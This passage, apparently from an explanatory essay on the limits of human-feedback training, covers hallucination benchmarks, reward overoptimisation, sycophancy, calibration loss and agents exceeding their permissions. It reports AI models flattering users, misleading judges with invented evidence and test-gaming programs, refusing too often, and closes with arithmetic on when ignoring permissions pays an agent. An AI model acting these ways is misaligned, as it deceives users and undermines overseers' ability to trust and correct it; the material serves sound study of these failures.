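Another possible reason comes from the optimum, where, with a β of 1, a 5-point lead in reward raises an answer's probability from one in a million to only 0.015 percent, but from 1 percent to 60 percent. If training on images makes a correct description of a scene that much more likely before feedback, the same feedback will raise its probability by far more. A reward model could also benefit from training on images, since it usually starts from a pretrained network and can't penalise an error that it fails to detect.

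Although its models weren't trained on images, InstructGPT provides some indirect evidence that the starting network matters. On TruthfulQA, human feedback training made the largest model much more truthful but didn't help the smallest. The larger network probably held more correct answers for feedback to select, but it may also have been better at learning from feedback.

Existing image studies don't settle the question. Wu and colleagues varied the images in pretraining but tested their models without any human feedback training. RLHF-V and MM-RLHF applied feedback to finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of visual pretraining. A direct test would take Wu and colleagues' pairs of models, one trained with images and one with blanks, and give both the same demonstrations, reward model and number of training steps. If Sutskever is right, the gap between the two should widen after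 feedback, including on requests that contain no picture.

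## What does human feedback training fail to fix?

Human feedback training has not ended hallucination. Because it trains models on people's approval, it can also make them flatter users, defend wrong answers more convincingly and sound surer than they should. Better human judgements would prevent some of these problems, but some would remain even if every judgement were correct.

### The forecast of 2023

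Smith told Sutskever in their 2023 interview that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever was "not that confident" that such limitations would still exist in two years. He said people would teach the model that made-up answers are never acceptable. According to the transcript on HackerNoon, he saw "quite a high chance" that this would end hallucination completely, but added "let's find out".

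The two years ended in early 2025. That November, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, published results from a benchmark of expert questions that lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28 percent, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

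A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1 percent. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, had the highest accuracy in the later results, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than two thirds of those it failed to get right. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes the same pattern in GPT-5.5, which answered more questions correctly than its peers but also gave wrong answers more often.

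Hallucination rates are higher in long answers, which contain many claims. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and asks them to cite sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, and that the same model without search hallucinated in about 60 percent. Newer models may do better.

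Models that write code still sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, and they have hardly improved on this. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected nearly 40,000 answers from each of five models. Depending on the model, 3.63 to 5.02 percent of the packages mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.59 percent for the best model in a 2024 study.

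Sutskever's forecast that hallucination would go away "completely" was therefore wrong, though it has become much rarer in some models. Developers changed many things in those years, so human feedback alone can't explain either the improvement or the hallucination that remains.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of hallucination. The first part concerns pretraining and applies even if the training text contains no errors.

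Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text is a good guide to how many it leaves out, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can expect to find many more. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

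Their more general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. They take an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in recognising − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the statements, at least 0.2 − 2/364 − δ of what it writes must be wrong, or about 19.5 percent minus δ. Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

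This limit applies to base models. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text, which makes δ large and removes the limit. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof of a stronger claim, that no language model can be right about every possible input. The same reply applies to that claim, because a model doesn't have to answer every input.

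The second part explains why further training hasn't taught models to say "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it scores 20 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

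They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the question with a 20 percent chance, the scores are:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
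|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time and wrong 26 percent, because it declined to answer about half the questions. The older model is more accurate by 2 percentage points, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

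This explanation assumes that developers train their models to do well on tests. That is reasonable, and automatic checks in reinforcement learning often use the same scoring directly. Human judges can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model may score an invented answer above an admission of ignorance. But judges don't always prefer confidence, and InstructGPT's excessive hedging probably came from contractors who rewarded humility.

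### Too much of a learned reward

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices well becomes a worse guide as a language model is trained harder to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score its answers.

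The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the learned reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

gold score = d (a − b ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The distance d shows how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a was nearly the same for every size of reward model. A larger reward model has a smaller b, which makes the peak both higher and later. The effect is easy to see with made-up values, taking a as 1 and b as 0.4 for a small reward model and 0.3 for a larger one:

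| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score, small reward model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
| Gold score, larger reward model | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Training should stop at a distance of about 4.5 with the small reward model and about 10 with the larger one, because the answers get worse beyond those points.

Random error in the learned reward can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers whose learned reward is 2 points above average will then have gold scores 1 point above average, on average. The learned reward exaggerates the improvement, but answers with a higher learned reward still tend to be better. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors, for example on answers unlike any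 in its training data.

The penalty for departing from the reference model didn't solve the problem in this experiment. It made training settle earlier, but at a given distance from the reference model the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training the reward models on more comparisons helped, although they hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000.

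Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They chose a formula for its curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, so the formula is unlikely to fit the data by accident.

Unlike human judges, who often disagree, the gold model gives consistent judgements, and it has the same architecture as the reward models that learned from it. The rise and fall is therefore more likely to carry over to human judgements than the exact numbers are.

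Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score for DPO and related methods, and found that the same formula fitted. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of additional comparisons, which would help a developer decide how much human feedback to buy.

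### Agreeing with the user

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model learns this preference along with the others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants consistently tailored their answers to users' views, a behavior called sycophancy, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

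In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a trial with users had gone well, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

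The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will give it good ratings. To detect flattery, a company needs a test for which it already knows the right answers.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 13 saved versions of open models, from the base model to release. Base models largely kept their stated answers when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes gave them up. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

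Human comparisons can't be the only cause, because some versions trained only on worked examples also gave in. Many of the examples people write probably show an assistant politely accepting a correction, and a model may learn the politeness without learning to check whether the user is right. A developer could reduce this by including examples in which the user is wrong and the assistant holds its position.

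Training that removes one kind of sycophancy may leave others in place. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed kinds in 948 situations. The answers were so alike that a program reading only the text identified the kind just 57.8 percent of the time, but the network's internal activity separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Some of that separation may come from differences between the situations, so the kinds may not really be distinct.

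Sycophancy is also hard to measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it, but no research on whether people perceive the measured answers as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the objection as evidence, which is sensible if the user is usually right. Yao and colleagues address this by varying the stated reliability of the person who objects.

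### Answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether feedback training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the right answers for both, so they could compare people's judgements with those answers before and after reinforcement learning.

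They hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct decisions. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the public website Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. All figures in the table are in percent or percentage points:

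| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors before | Judges' errors after | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 18.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the specific reward model, judges ended up less accurate than random guessing.

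After training, the model supported its wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that judges wrote.

No human judgements went into the reward for the programming experiment, which makes its result less surprising. Wen and colleagues had noticed that judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward favours programs that work only in simple cases. But its correlation with a judge's opinion was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two judges, so it was a fair imitation of hurried human feedback.

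The question-answering result is stronger evidence because both of its reward models were trained on data from people, and those who provided the data for the specific reward model had no time limit. However, the models had only 7 billion parameters, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. The study shows that ordinary feedback training can make models mislead people, but not how often this happens in current products.

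### What judges can't supply

More judges wouldn't necessarily have helped. With the specific reward model, people accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers after training. If three people judged each answer independently with that error rate, a majority would accept 72 percent of them. Voting cancels out errors only when each judge is right more often than not. On problems nobody on the panel can check, such as a long proof or an unfamiliar legal question, people have to rely on how an answer looks, which is what misled them in this experiment.

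Voting also can't settle disagreements about taste. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one. The reward model will score the blunt answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimum multiplies the blunt answer's odds by 1.5<sup>50</sup>, or about 640 million, so almost everyone gets the blunt answer. This happens even when the judges make no mistakes, because a single reward can't represent two groups who want different things unless the model also learns which group a user belongs to.

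### Lost calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the later version was much less so.

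The formula for the optimum explains why perfect judgements would have the same effect. Suppose a calibrated model faces many similar questions with two options, and gives the better option a probability of 0.6. Right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, so the two options earn 0.6 and 0.4 points on average. With a β of 0.2, training multiplies the better option's odds by

e<sup>(0.6 − 0.4)/0.2</sup> = e ≈ 2.7

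and its probability rises to 0.80. With a β of 0.02, it rises above 0.999. The option is still right only 60 percent of the time. Training for the highest reward pushes the model to choose its best guess every time, and its probabilities then show what it will choose rather than how likely it is to be right.

Some of this damage is easy to reverse. Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant. In the example, a constant of 3.5 would bring 0.80 back to 0.60. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested temperature scaling and two forms of additional training on two models trained with DPO. All three methods improved calibration, and one of the forms of additional training had the lowest error.

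Models also seem to retain the underlying information about uncertainty after human feedback training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. Users see words rather than probabilities, so this helps them only if the model learns to express its doubts. The title of a 2026 study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, suggests that models still often fail to do so.

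### Results of the proposed remedies

Rewarding "I don't know" is the most direct remedy for guessing, and the two OpenAI models' SimpleQA results show how much it could help. The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one and lost only 2 points of accuracy. The models also differ in other ways, so scoring may not explain the whole difference. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

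A model can also decline too often. In the study of invented packages, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5 percent of the prompts, which gave it the lowest share of answers containing an invented package. But among the packages it did mention, it had the highest share of invented ones. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, makes the same point about a model that answers every question with "I don't know". Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, warns there that changing pretraining to favour such answers could have side effects that nobody can yet predict.

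Web search lets a model look up facts instead of relying on memory. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, it reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7 percent, according to The Decoder. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Search therefore prevents most invented sources but leaves many false reports of what real sources contain. These are harder for a human judge to notice, because the link works and the judge has to read the source to find the error.

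Researchers have also tried to detect misleading answers from a network's internal activity. Wen and colleagues used a probe that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The probe did no better than chance on their own models, whose misleading answers were a by-product of ordinary training. They conclude that judges need better help checking answers, but their study doesn't test any such help.

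### Agents that exceed their instructions

All these problems concern answers that a person can at least read. An agent, a model that carries out a task with tools, may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. To do what was asked, it must also leave alone anything it has no permission to touch.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, calls the model the best-aligned in the world. The scores it reports on tests of ability, such as 98 percent on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, can't support that claim, because a model can do well on such tests and still take actions that nobody authorised.

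An agent may exceed its instructions for reasons other than human feedback. Developers train agents largely on tasks that a program checks, and if the program checks only the final result, an agent that overstepped its permissions along the way still gets full reward. The agent's instructions and the tools it can use also affect whether it oversteps.

Such a reward could encourage an agent to exceed its permissions. Suppose an agent finishes 60 percent of its tasks if it respects its permissions and 90 percent if it ignores them. It earns 1 point for each finished task and loses 2 for each violation that people or programs notice. If they notice one violation in ten, ignoring permissions earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points per task on average, more than the 0.6 for respecting them. If they notice one in five, ignoring permissions earns only 0.5, and training favours respecting them.
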